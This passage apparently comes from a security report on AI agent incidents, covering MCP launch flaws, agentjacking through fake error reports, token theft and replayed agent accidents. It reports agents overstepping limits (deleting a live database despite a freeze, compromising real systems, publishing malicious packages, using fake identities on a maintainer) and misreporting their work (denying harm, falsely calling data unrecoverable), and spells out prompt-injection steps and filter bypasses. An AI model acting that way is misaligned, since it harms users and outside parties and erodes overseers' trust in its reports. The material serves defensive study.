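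It is hard to tell how many servers have adopted the newer rules. In the Censys data, 89.4% of servers reported the March 2025 version, which Censys mistook for the latest, and 0.7% reported the November version. But an MCP client first proposes a version, and a server that supports it replies with the same one, so these figures may reflect which version the scanner proposed.

### The dispute over launching local servers

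In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* described what the company considers a critical flaw in how MCP starts local servers. MCP's software development kit (SDK) runs a command from the agent's settings to start the server, but doesn't check whether the command starts an MCP server. If somebody enters a command that deletes files, the SDK deletes the files and then reports an error because no server responded.

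This matters most when an outsider can choose the command. LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI applications, let people add MCP servers through a web page without logging in, so a stranger could enter any command and LangFlow's server would run it. OX Security found more than 915 copies of LangFlow on the internet. Letta, another platform for building agents, offered only remote connections on its web page, but its server also accepted instructions to launch a local one. By altering a request, OX ran a command on Letta's production machines.

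OX Security argues that this is a design flaw because developers inherit it, without warning, from the official kits in every supported programming language. Its researchers ran commands on six live platforms and sent more than 30 reports to individual projects. They list ten affected products with CVE entries, including LiteLLM; two of the products share a CVE number. Only three had a fix when OX published the list. OX says a single change to the kits would have protected them all.

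Anthropic declined to make that change. According to OX Security, Anthropic called the behaviour "expected", considered the launch mechanism a secure default, and held developers responsible for checking what they pass to it. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a critical commentary, quotes Anthropic's reply that the behaviour is "an explicit part" of how local connections work. When OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026, Anthropic had already donated MCP to the Linux Foundation, as Tom's Hardware notes, so it no longer formally owned the standard.

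Anthropic is right that a mechanism for starting programs has to run commands. A user who sets up a server on their own computer could run the same command without MCP. Smimite, a developer who checked an MCP server against OX's findings, considers the finding narrower than the headline suggests because it applies only where untrusted people can influence the launch command. By that standard, LangFlow and Letta each made an implementation error by letting outsiders supply a command that only the operator should control.

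But the number of separate teams that made the same error is evidence that the kits make it too easy. OX Security proposed, among other changes, that the kits run arbitrary commands only if developers set an option with "unsafe" in its name. This would have alerted developers who didn't know about the danger, though it wouldn't have stopped anyone who set the option carelessly. The change would have required some work for existing products but little else.

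OX also proposed a list of permitted commands, but attackers could have bypassed such a list in the official kits unless it also specified the options allowed with each command. Flowise, another tool for building agents, already allowed only certain commands and removed special characters. One permitted command was npx, which downloads and runs JavaScript programs and is a common way to start MCP servers. OX got past the filter by using an npx option that runs any other command. The same method worked on a product called Upsonic.

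The agent in Windsurf, a code editor, could edit the file that contains the launch commands. OX planted instructions on a web page that led the agent to add a malicious server to this file, and Windsurf started the server without asking the user. OX calls this a "zero-click" attack, although the victim first had to visit the page and copy a prompt from it. Windsurf could have prevented the attack by requiring the user's approval for any change to the file.

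The number of vulnerabilities and affected products depends on whether the launch mechanism is considered a flaw in MCP itself. If it is, there is one vulnerability, and it affects every product built on the kits. If the problem is a series of implementation errors, there are at least nine vulnerabilities, and products that never accept a command from outsiders are unaffected. OX Security counts it as one flaw in its headline figure of more than 150 million downloads. The commentary by flyingpenguin lists 73 million downloads of MCP's Python kit, 57 million of LiteLLM and 22 million of FastMCP, totaling 152 million. This total probably counts some installations twice, because installing a product that depends on the kit can also download the kit.

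The estimate of up to 200,000 vulnerable servers has a similar weakness, because a server may use the launch mechanism without letting strangers choose the command. OX demonstrated attacks on live platforms in its own tests. Its account of them is headed "Real-World Exploitation", but doesn't describe a criminal using the method or an organisation losing data through it.

### Agent2Agent

Agent2Agent (A2A), the protocol between agents, lets an agent find another agent, learn what it offers, and hold a conversation with it. For example, the invoicing firm's agent might ask a travel company's agent to book a trip. Each agent has to decide whether the other is genuine and which of its requests to carry out.

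Girnus and colleagues found 285 A2A agents on the internet as of December 2025, and none required proof of identity. Some could manage other agents, so a stranger instructing one of them might gain control of several. Others had settings that referred to addresses inside their owners' networks, which an attacker might use to reach systems not otherwise open to the internet.

Many of the agents went offline and came back within a day, which suggests that most were tests. Travel and customer service was the most common business use, with 25 agents. Girnus and colleagues compare this to the early days of MCP, before it had a standard login. They describe several possible attacks on A2A, such as impersonating a trusted agent, but report no actual victims. With so few agents in serious use, an absence of reported harm would be weak evidence that the protocol is safe.

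## Trusted connections turned against their owner

An attacker may get in even when every package, add-on and server in a deployment is genuine and works as its makers intended. When the invoicing firm connects its agent to an accounting service, an employee logs in and approves a list of permissions, and the service issues a token. The token gives the agent delegated access, so it can act for the firm when the employee is away. The service checks that the token is valid, but that check doesn't show whether the agent is correcting an invoice for the firm or copying it for somebody else. The South Korean lawyer Lee Kwang-wook points out in a column, *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까* (2026), that a successful login does not guarantee that the work that follows is legitimate.

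An attacker can steal the token or get the agent to use it for them. Security researchers call a program a "confused deputy" if someone tricks it into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. The term comes from a 1988 article by the programmer Norm Hardy about a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to the folder that held its owner's billing records. A user who had no right to change the billing file told the compiler to save some output under that file's name, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

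The dishonest customer's ticket at the invoicing firm works the same way, by getting the agent to look up other people's addresses, which the customer can't do. EchoLeak also turned Copilot into a confused deputy. Hardy's compiler at least kept its instructions separate from the code it was translating, which a language model cannot do.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

Salesloft sells software for sales teams, including a chatbot called Drift. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records, and Salesloft held the tokens for those connections. In August 2025, attackers obtained the tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the breach, reports that the attackers used them from 8 August until at least 18 August to export large amounts of data from many companies'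 Salesforce accounts.

The attackers first counted each company's customer accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases. They then retrieved the records, with one query set to return up to 10,000 support cases, and searched them for passwords and keys to other services, including Amazon's cloud. Google believes the attackers mainly wanted these credentials. A company that had kept a cloud password in a support case could therefore lose data from a system it had never connected to Drift.

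Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens on 20 August. Salesloft initially indicated that the campaign had not affected customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and used them to get into a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens connected to the product as potentially compromised.

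Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, some of which may not have lost any data. But Google's investigators found that the attackers had exported companies' records, which is much stronger evidence of harm than a download count.

Larsen and colleagues found no flaw in Salesforce itself. The attackers presented a valid token, and Salesforce returned the data that the token allowed. The victims' passwords and login checks didn't stop them, because an employee had already passed those checks when connecting Drift. The attackers also didn't need to infect a victim's computers.

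Customers could still have made Drift's tokens harder to misuse by setting their Salesforce accounts to accept them only from Salesloft's network addresses. Google published 20 addresses linked to the attackers, and 18 were exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The restriction would have blocked requests from those 18.

### Whether Drift was an agent incident

The Hacker News calls Drift an AI chat agent, and so does *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* (Foulger, 2026), an analysis from the security company Darktrace. Google's investigators call it a third-party application and describe the theft without mentioning AI.

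The breach can reasonably be treated as ordinary token theft. Google describes no prompt injection, and the attackers didn't need to mislead the chatbot to use its tokens. A calendar tool or web form with the same tokens would have exposed the same records, so the breach would probably fail the AI Incident Database's causal test. Drift also may not meet the definition of an agent, since a chatbot can answer visitors and record their details without choosing its own tools.

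However, the companies had given Drift this access so that an AI product could work with their records. Kumar and colleagues' registry counts delegated access as an agent-specific mechanism, so the breach could qualify for inclusion. A firm deciding whether to connect an agent to its customer database also has to consider what happens if the agent's supplier loses the token. This risk grows with each connection, and an agent that handles email, code and billing needs more connections than a web form does.

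The breach therefore counts as harm from connecting AI products to company data, but it is not evidence that models are easy to hijack.

### Agentjacking

In June 2026, Tenet Security, which sells protection for agents, described an attack it calls "agentjacking" in *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026). The attack makes an agent misuse its access without anyone stealing a token. It goes through Sentry, an error-monitoring company whose MCP server lets agents read reports of software faults.

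Websites that use Sentry contain a public key that visitors' browsers use to send in error reports. The key can only send reports and can't read them, so Sentry considers it safe to publish. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker copies the key from a website's code and sends Sentry a report of an error that never happened.
2. The report contains a section headed "Resolution", formatted like Sentry's own advice, with a command to run.
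3. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved errors, and the agent fetches the fake report through Sentry's MCP server.
4. The agent runs the command, which downloads a package from npm and runs it with the developer's access.

Tenet used its own test package, but a criminal's package could search for cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private code repositories.

Hackread's *Agentjacking* quotes Tenet's summary that "every action in the chain is authorized". Sentry accepts error reports from the public, and its MCP server passes them to the agent, which the developer has asked to fix errors. The attacker is allowed to send a report but not to run programs on the developer's computer. The agent can run programs there, and runs them for the attacker.

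Tenet found 2,388 organisations whose public keys could be used to submit fake reports, but an organisation is at risk only if it also lets an agent read those reports. Agents at more than 100 organisations ran the test package, including one at a technology company worth about $250 billion. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, also reports an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, but does not give the number of attempts.

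The 85% is probably the share of trials in which an agent ran the command after reading the report, since The Next Web's *Agentjacking* attributes the rate to controlled tests. It can't be the share of exposed organisations whose agents ran the command, because 100 is only about 4% of 2,388. An organisation's actual risk also depends on whether an attacker sends it a report and whether a developer then asks an agent to look at it.

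Tenet's results are also hard to classify, because its package ran at real organisations. If those organisations had not agreed to the test, Kumar and colleagues would probably count it as realised harm in their registry, as they did with the earlier demonstration, which ran on the machines of users who hadn't consented.

Some evidence suggests that criminals are trying something similar. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that the security company Forever Security found an AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder. The file contained instructions for a coding agent to install a known malicious npm package. Forever Security says it stopped the agent before any code ran. The company couldn't determine how the file got there.

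Tenet also told the agents to treat tool results as untrusted, but they still ran the command. In an interview with TechSpective (2026), Tenet's Barak Sternberg suggested that the agent sees the fix as the result of its own investigation, so a warning about outside data doesn't seem to apply. Tenet's tests can't confirm this explanation.

Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June. Sentry declined to fix the underlying cause, which it called "technically not defensible", but added a filter for the text in Tenet's demonstration. An attacker could get past the filter by rewording the report. Still, Sentry has a point, because an attacker can get any key that a visitor's browser can use. According to TechSpective, Cloudflare and Datadog use public keys in the same way, and The Next Web notes that support tickets and GitHub issues carry the same risk.

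### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. The FBI attributes the theft to a North Korean group, but North Korea denies this. The table is based on Binance's report of 3 November, as described in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) and *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026).

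| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June | Engineer A, who worked on Binance's wallets, clicked a malicious search advertisement and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a tool for installing software. Binance replaced the computer and credentials, but the attackers had learnt about the engineer's role and colleagues. |
| September | A fake recruiter contacted Engineer B, who later downloaded a malicious coding test onto a work computer. |
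| 20 October | From Engineer B's computer, the attackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the computers of Engineers A and C. Engineer A's held a token for deploying software. |
| 29 October | From Engineer C's computer, the attackers used Engineer A's stolen credentials to deploy a program against the service that signs withdrawals. Five wallets lost 233 million units of the currency XRP within four minutes, and the attackers then took other currencies. |

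Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues that the only new element of the Binance hack was the attackers' use of the victim's own AI. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal describes the other steps, such as a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software, as familiar and says that none of them required a model.

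The sequence of events supports Segal, since the AI tool appears in only one step. Neither Muncaster nor Constantin explains how the tool worked, so it is unclear how new that step was. The attackers may have misled the tool with planted instructions, as in agentjacking. But if Engineer B's account simply let them use the tool to run commands on colleagues' computers, the tool served the same purpose as ordinary remote-administration software. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls.

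The AI tool accounts for only part of the loss. It gave the attackers access to two more computers, but they then needed the deployment token to reach the service that signed withdrawals. Constantin therefore overstates the tool's role in writing that the attackers used it to take control of the wallets. The attackers had also infected Engineer A's previous computer in June without the tool, so they might have found another way in.

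In the final step, which resembles the case of Hardy's compiler, the attackers apparently got a service with legitimate authority over Binance's wallets to approve their withdrawals. Binance's first statement, *Security Incident Update*, reports no evidence that anyone stole the private keys, the secret codes that authorise transfers from the wallets. Binance has promised to cover customers' losses, and by 3 November about $2.85 billion of the stolen money had been frozen or intercepted.

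### Short-lived tokens

A stolen token is less useful if it expires soon and the thief can't get a new one. The LiteLLM key that leaked in May 2026, for example, would have been useless by October if it had expired after a month. The Drift attackers had at least ten days to use their tokens, but The Hacker News reports that they also stole refresh tokens, which a program exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. Making the access tokens expire after an hour would have made little difference while the refresh tokens still worked.

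Replacing credentials has a similar limit. Binance did this after the June infection, and the attackers had to start again with another engineer. In October they controlled Engineer A's new computer, so they could probably have taken any new token as it arrived. Expiring credentials don't help against agentjacking, because the agent uses its own current access.

### Narrow permissions

The clearest evidence that narrow permissions limit the damage comes from Drift's email connection. The attackers could reach only the Google Workspace accounts that customers had connected to Drift, not other mailboxes at the same companies. Google doesn't give exact numbers, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

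Lee recommends separating permission to view records from permission to change them, and permission to draft messages from permission to send them. Permission to view can itself be too broad, since the Drift attackers did their damage by reading records. A company that used Drift only to record new sales leads could have blocked it from reading old support cases, where the attackers looked for passwords.

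Agentjacking is harder to contain this way, because developers want their agents to install packages and run commands. David C's rule is that a model should have no more privileges than the party whose text it handles. That would bar an agent from running commands after it has read error reports that anyone can submit. A less restrictive option is to run the agent on an isolated machine with no stored keys and a list of approved packages. The fake report could still mislead the agent, but an unapproved package wouldn't install. Tenet's claim that no security control detects the attack is too strong for organisations with such limits, because the steps are all authorised only if the organisation lets its agent install anything.

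Someone has to maintain the list, though, and a developer who needs a new package has to wait. TechSpective reports Sternberg's view that AI developers don't know the business well enough to tell a legitimate installation from a malicious one. The deploying organisation would therefore have to write the list itself.

### User confirmation

Asking a user to approve each action could not have stopped the Drift breach, because the attackers used the tokens directly, without an agent. In agentjacking, the developer could refuse the command, but it looks like a diagnostic step and arrives just after the developer has asked for a fix. Hackread reports that the attack also worked in automated cloud pipelines, where there may be nobody to approve or refuse the command.

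Confirmation is more useful for rare actions whose consequences are easy to recognise. At Binance, someone asked to approve a transfer of millions of XRP to an unfamiliar address would have had an obvious reason to refuse. The request would have had to reach that person on a system the attackers didn't control, since they had already taken over three engineers' computers.

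## Harm done by agents when nobody attacks them

An agent can also do damage when there is no thief, malicious add-on or planted instruction. Suppose an engineer at the invoicing firm asks the agent to test its fix for the date fault. The test program clears its database before each run, and somebody has set it to use the live product's database. The agent runs the tests, as most programmers would, and erases every customer's records.

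The firm has good reason to treat this as a security incident, because it has lost its data just as it would in an attack and the same staff have to restore it. Some precautions work in both cases, such as denying the agent write access to the live database. But most defences against attackers would not have helped, since there were no injected prompts to filter, the packages were genuine, and nobody had stolen a token. A firm that bought such defences because of a count of "agent security incidents" would still be exposed to this accident. It therefore makes sense to count these events as realised harm, but separately from attacks.

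### The incidents in ROGUE-AI

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on such accidents. Its system, ROGUE-AI, rebuilds reported incidents offline and runs current models through them to see whether the harm happens again.

The researchers used AI agents to search the web for events, first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, in which an agent's action had caused harm or served an attacker. The search found 253 reports. Checking each one against the most detailed available source confirmed 244, although 76 of those needed a correction. Two reports conflicted with their sources. In one, according to its headline, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation attributed the deletion to human error.

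Of the 244 confirmed incidents, 199 met the remaining conditions, chiefly that the harm came from an action the agent chose. Researchers demonstrated 89 of these on released products, and all but one involved an attacker. Another 72 caused harm in the real world, and 62 of those (86%) had no attacker. Prompt injection accounted for 76 of the 89 demonstrations but only two of the 72 real-world cases.

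Data loss was the most common real-world harm, with 32 cases. One user told an OpenClaw assistant only to suggest emails for deletion. The assistant condensed its record of the conversation, lost that instruction and deleted more than 200 emails. Another agent, which controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, sent away about $441,000 after mixing up the units of an amount.

The 86% without an attacker is a share of only those incidents in which the agent chose the harmful action, not of all harmful agent incidents. This excludes many of the largest thefts. No agent made a decision when malware in LiteLLM copied keys or when thieves used Drift's tokens, so neither case would qualify, however many organisations it harmed. Publicity probably raises the figure further, because the owner of an emptied database notices at once and may post about it, while a thief who plants instructions tries to leave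 no sign.

ROGUE-AI also lists ten attack campaigns known from threat reports separately from its real-world cases. Including them would lower the share of cases without an attacker to 76%. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, which has different entry rules, the share is 42%.

Mislabelling is a smaller concern. Language models assigned the labels, and another model relabelled the 72 cases without seeing the original labels. In six cases, the new label differed from the original on whether there was an attacker. Even if all six were attacks, 56 of the 72 cases would still have had no attacker.

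### How often the harm happened again

Wang and colleagues built each replication in two versions that were meant to differ only in the reported cause of the harm. In one replication, for example, the tests use the live database in the incident version and a temporary one in the control. If the harm occurs only in the incident version, the reported cause is responsible. A program checks the files, records or payments at the end to determine whether harm occurred, because agents often misreport what they did. Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

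The researchers sorted the 199 incidents into 38 groups by setting and cause, and picked the best-documented ones from each group. With some additions, this gave 108 replications of 96 incidents, and all but two replications had a control. Each of the five models ran every version at least three times. The table shows the share of sessions that ended in harm.

| Model | All incidents | No attacker | Prompt injection | Malicious component | All controls |
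|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 18% | 20% | 7% | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 25% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 26% | 0% | 62% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 31% | 22% | 62% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 29% | 28% | 67% | 0% |

Harm occurred in 18% to 33% of incident sessions and at most 1% of control sessions, so the causes blamed for the incidents matter. Every incident session contains a hazard that has already led an agent to cause harm, so these rates do not measure how often agents cause harm in ordinary use. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of sessions on the 63 replications it completed, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models on the same replications.

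Accidents caused more harm than prompt injection for all five models, though for DeepSeek-V4-Flash the difference was only one percentage point. The prompt injection cases include a dozen published exploits, such as EchoLeak, that developers have had time to train their models against, and these succeeded in only 2 of 180 sessions. Malicious components, such as a skill with a hostile installer, did far more harm than either accidents or prompt injection. When all attacks are combined, three of the five models did more harm with an attacker than without one.

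ROGUE-AI reports a reproduction rate of 89%, using a lenient standard that counts a replication as reproduced if a single session ends in harm. In the main runs, the five models reproduced 57 of the 108 replications (53%), and for 32 of them the difference from the control was statistically significant. The researchers then retested the 51 failures. Older or weaker models reproduced 23 of these unchanged. Another 16 worked in later rounds, most of them after the researchers allowed more steps or restored a missing detail of the product, which brought the total to 96 (89%). Nearly all the reported mistakes are therefore possible for some model, but the 53% rate is a better guide to the five models in the main runs.

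The overall rates are also more reliable than the result for any one incident. Another model rebuilt 11 incidents from their records without seeing the original versions. The new versions ended in harm in 11 of 30 sessions, and the originals in 11 of 33. But the two versions of an incident agreed on whether the harm recurred in only 6 of the 11 cases.

### Which defences reduced the harm

The researchers also ran about half of the replications with defences taken from the incident reports or the makers' fixes. The table combines the results for all five models and includes incidents with and without attackers. The last column shows the results after the researchers altered the harmful action to get around the defence. They tested each defence on a different set of incidents, so small differences between the rows mean little.

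| Defence | Sessions with harm | After the action was altered |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model, or labels on outside text | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 |
| Limits on tools, such as spending caps and restricted credentials | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 |

Limits on tools failed mostly when they relied on the form of an action to identify harm. One check, for example, scanned outgoing messages for account balances but not their attachments. Asking the user for confirmation did so well partly because the simulated user approved only what the task required and, unlike real users, never tired of the requests. Confirmation can also keep agents from finishing tasks. GPT-5.6-luna finished 7 of 27 tasks with it, compared with 94 of 234 without any defence, though the other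 four models finished a larger share with it.

Many of the accidents happened because the agent did not recognise the danger. The researchers examined 164 harmful sessions by two of the models. In 64 of them, the agent had already read a tool result that revealed the hazard, but it never named the hazard before acting. The researchers then added a warning after each tool result and tested this on the incidents in which each model had failed most often. A warning that gave both the hazard and its consequence cut harm to 1 of 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but other models still caused harm in up to 62% of sessions. Repeating the user's own rule instead left the harm rate at 67% to 80%.

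Such a warning works only if somebody already knows about the hazard. An engineer who knew that the tests erased the live database would do better to run them on a different database than to write a warning.

### Replit's deletion of a live database

The shared database is based on a real case. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, whose product writes and runs software from plain-language descriptions. Nine days into the work, the agent deleted the production database, which held the app's live data. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records on executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

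Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. After the deletion, the agent reported that the data could not be restored. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data manually, according to Fortune (2025). The deletion caused actual harm, although its lasting effects were probably mostly lost time and worry.

Both accounts include the agent's explanation that it panicked after its database queries came back empty. That explanation may be unreliable, because a model produces such explanations the same way as any other text, and this agent had just been wrong about the backups. A firmer explanation is that Replit used one database for both development and the live app, which Lemkin had not realised. The agent could therefore reach the live data during routine development work.

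The backups worked that day, although the written freeze had failed. The Stack reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, described recovery as "a one-click restore". Replit explains in its documentation that its saved checkpoints include connected databases as well as code. Backups help only if the agent can't delete them too. In April 2026, a Cursor agent running on Claude erased a start-up's customer database and its backups in nine seconds, according to Channel Dive.

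Replit's main response was to separate the two databases. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported that the change was in beta testing and should reach all users within weeks. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the production database and can read it only through a read-only copy. Unlike the freeze, this protects the data even if the model doesn't follow instructions. But some apps that users had copied from other apps still shared a database with the original until Replit shut those databases down on 8 June 2026.

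Live data can still be lost despite the separation. If the agent has changed the structure of the development database, Replit makes the same changes to the live one when the user publishes a new version of the app. Removing a column from the live database deletes the data in it. Replit flags such changes and makes them only after the user approves.

Replit also announced a planning mode, in which users can discuss a project with the agent without risking changes. SaaStr welcomed it but doubted that it would enforce a freeze, because users still cannot lock the code while the agent is in its normal mode.

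ROGUE-AI tested a version of the incident, and its results support blaming the shared database. The models erased the live records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions. The result varied by model, however, and GPT-5.6-luna erased nothing in 60 repeated sessions. Wang and colleagues also tested two released products, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both asked for permission because of the freeze, and no data was lost in six sessions.

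The replication also differs from SaaStr's account in that its agent erases the records by running tests, while SaaStr describes destructive commands that followed the empty queries. The experiment confirms that sharing a database is dangerous, but it doesn't establish exactly how Replit's agent deleted SaaStr's data.

### Agents that intruded on outsiders

Replit's agent harmed the person using it. In 2026, agents also broke into systems belonging to people who had nothing to do with the agents' work, in several cases during security tests.

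Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, first reported on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. According to a separate Anthropic assessment, testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 compromised a real website that had the same name as its fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. The models were running without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour.

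A larger case began in OpenAI's tests the same month. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of findings by the companies and an independent investigator, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Without any person directing them to, 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reported that the agents had reached internal datasets and service credentials in the breach.

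The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people or organisations, spread over 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. The runs are a poor basis for estimating how often agents take such actions, because some agents found and reused accounts and material that earlier agents had left behind.

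In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards against misuse, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible within the rules. AISI has no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. By the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI had scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour it might have missed.

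AISI declared a security incident although nobody had attacked it. The label is easier to justify from the project's side, because the maintainer faced malicious code and a deceptive contributor. Careful review protected the project, as it would have against a human attacker. But AISI needed to restrict what its own agents could reach, and has since begun adding tighter network controls and live monitoring to its tests.

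AISI later tested whether OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra would behave similarly, this time in simulations with no access to real systems. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, report that it tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29% of samples. The figure was 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5, which the researchers tested on fewer scenarios. They designed the scenarios to draw out this behaviour and switched off OpenAI's safeguards, so the 29% figure does not show how often it would happen in ordinary use. GPT-6 Astra also sometimes recognised that it was in a simulation, which may have made it more willing to attack.

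Clearer instructions reduced such attacks. In the ten scenarios that had most often led to them, adding a sentence that ruled out every target not on the list cut them from 26 of 50 samples to 4 of 49. Requests for permission were less reliable. In the same scenarios without that sentence, GPT-6 Astra asked to take a specific action in 82% of samples and always received the same automatic reply, a general message to continue. It treated this as permission in 44% of samples. Organisations that leave agents running unattended therefore have to make such requests wait for a person, because an agent may treat an automatic reply as approval.

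## What a base rate requires, and what vulnerability records show

ROGUE-AI collected reports of harmful incidents and replayed some of them with current models, and the AI Security Institute designed its simulations to draw out attacks, so neither set of results shows how often an ordinary deployment goes wrong. That would require a base rate, which is the number of harmful events divided by exposure, the amount of opportunity for harm. One organisation that runs agents for a year adds one organisation-year of exposure. If 5,000 organisations each ran agents for six months and suffered 50 thefts between them, the exposure would be 2,500 organisation-years and the base rate would be two thefts per 100 organisation-years.

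Exposure can also mean the number of agent runs, and the choice of unit can reverse a trend. If the invoicing firm's agent becomes half as likely to delete something by mistake on each run, but the firm runs it four times as often, accidents per organisation double. Runs are the better unit for accidents, because an accident can happen on each run. Organisation-years are better for stolen tokens, because a thief can use them while the agent is idle.

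Mengesha and colleagues propose a template that requires analysts to state these choices: how many harms of a given kind occur in a given period among a group with a given exposure? For the invoicing firm's industry, the question might be how many of the organisations whose agents can write to a live database lose data through those agents each year. The size of the group is often as hard to find as the number of harms, because companies rarely publish how widely people use their AI systems.

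*Exposed by Design* (2026) cites registry counts of more than 21,000 publicly reachable MCP servers. That figure leaves out servers on users' own machines and private networks, and probably includes many that nobody uses. Dividing a number of thefts by 21,000 would therefore give a rate that looks precise but doesn't describe the organisations at risk.

### How reported incidents can double while the true rate falls

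Most harmful events never reach a public list. Somebody has to detect the event, somebody has to disclose it, and whoever records it has to recognise that an agent was involved. The number of reported incidents is therefore a product of five things:

reported incidents = true rate × exposure × chance of detection × chance of disclosure × chance of attribution to an agent

Each chance applies only to events that passed the previous step. Users of postmark-mcp were unlikely to notice a problem because their emails still arrived normally. A firm that discovers a stolen token may replace it and tell nobody. Even a well-documented breach can fail at the last step, as the Drift breach would for anyone who relied on Google's account, because that account doesn't mention AI.

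The figures in this example are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations running agents all year | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| True rate per 100 organisations | 4 | 2 |
| Incidents that happened | 400 | 400 |
| Detected | 200 (50%) | 200 (50%) |
| Disclosed | 20 (10% of those detected) | 25 (12.5%) |
| Attributed to an agent | 10 (50% of those disclosed) | 20 (80%) |

Reported incidents doubled even though the true rate halved. The number of actual incidents stayed at 400 because twice as many organisations were running agents, so the whole increase in reports came from slightly more disclosure and much better attribution. Dividing reports by the number of organisations running agents would not have shown the improvement, because the result is one reported incident per 1,000 organisations in both years.

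Mengesha and colleagues recommend comparing trends instead of absolute numbers, since a bias that stays the same from year to year cancels out. In the example, the bias changes from year to year, and it probably does in real reporting too. Atherton of the AI Incident Database told TIME that the rise in recorded AI incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny, and that journalists cover only some incidents. Legal duties to report serious incidents may also increase disclosure even if agents' behavior doesn't change.

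Anyone who knew the three chances could calculate the true number of incidents by dividing the number of reports by each chance in turn. In the second year, dividing 20 reports by 50%, 12.5% and 80% gives 400 incidents. If the chance of disclosure was 5% instead of 12.5%, the same 20 reports would imply 1,000. Mengesha and colleagues advise analysts to give no estimate when the highest plausible number is more than 100 times the lowest.

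The formula also assumes that every report is correct. Errors add to the total. For example, the OECD monitor labelled SearchLeak an incident without evidence of a victim, and news headlines wrongly blamed an agent for deleting a Swedish television season.

### TrendAI's count of AI vulnerabilities

The CVE catalogue avoids some of these difficulties because it is public and far larger than any list of agent incidents. Each entry records a flaw, so the catalogue can show what proportion of known software flaws are in agents, if the people sorting the entries decide sensibly what counts as an agent. It can't show how often those flaws cause harm.

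Girnus and colleagues at TrendAI searched the CVE catalogue by keyword, then had a language model check the matches. They classified 2,130 of the 48,164 CVEs from 2025 (4.42%) as AI-related.

| Year | All CVEs | AI-related | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 18,672 | 178 | 0.95% |
| 2019 | 19,200 | 201 | 1.05% |
| 2020 | 19,776 | 194 | 0.98% |
| 2021 | 22,304 | 539 | 2.42% |
| 2022 | 26,491 | 569 | 2.15% |
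| 2023 | 29,357 | 692 | 2.36% |
| 2024 | 40,844 | 1,583 | 3.87% |
| 2025 | 48,164 | 2,130 | 4.42% |

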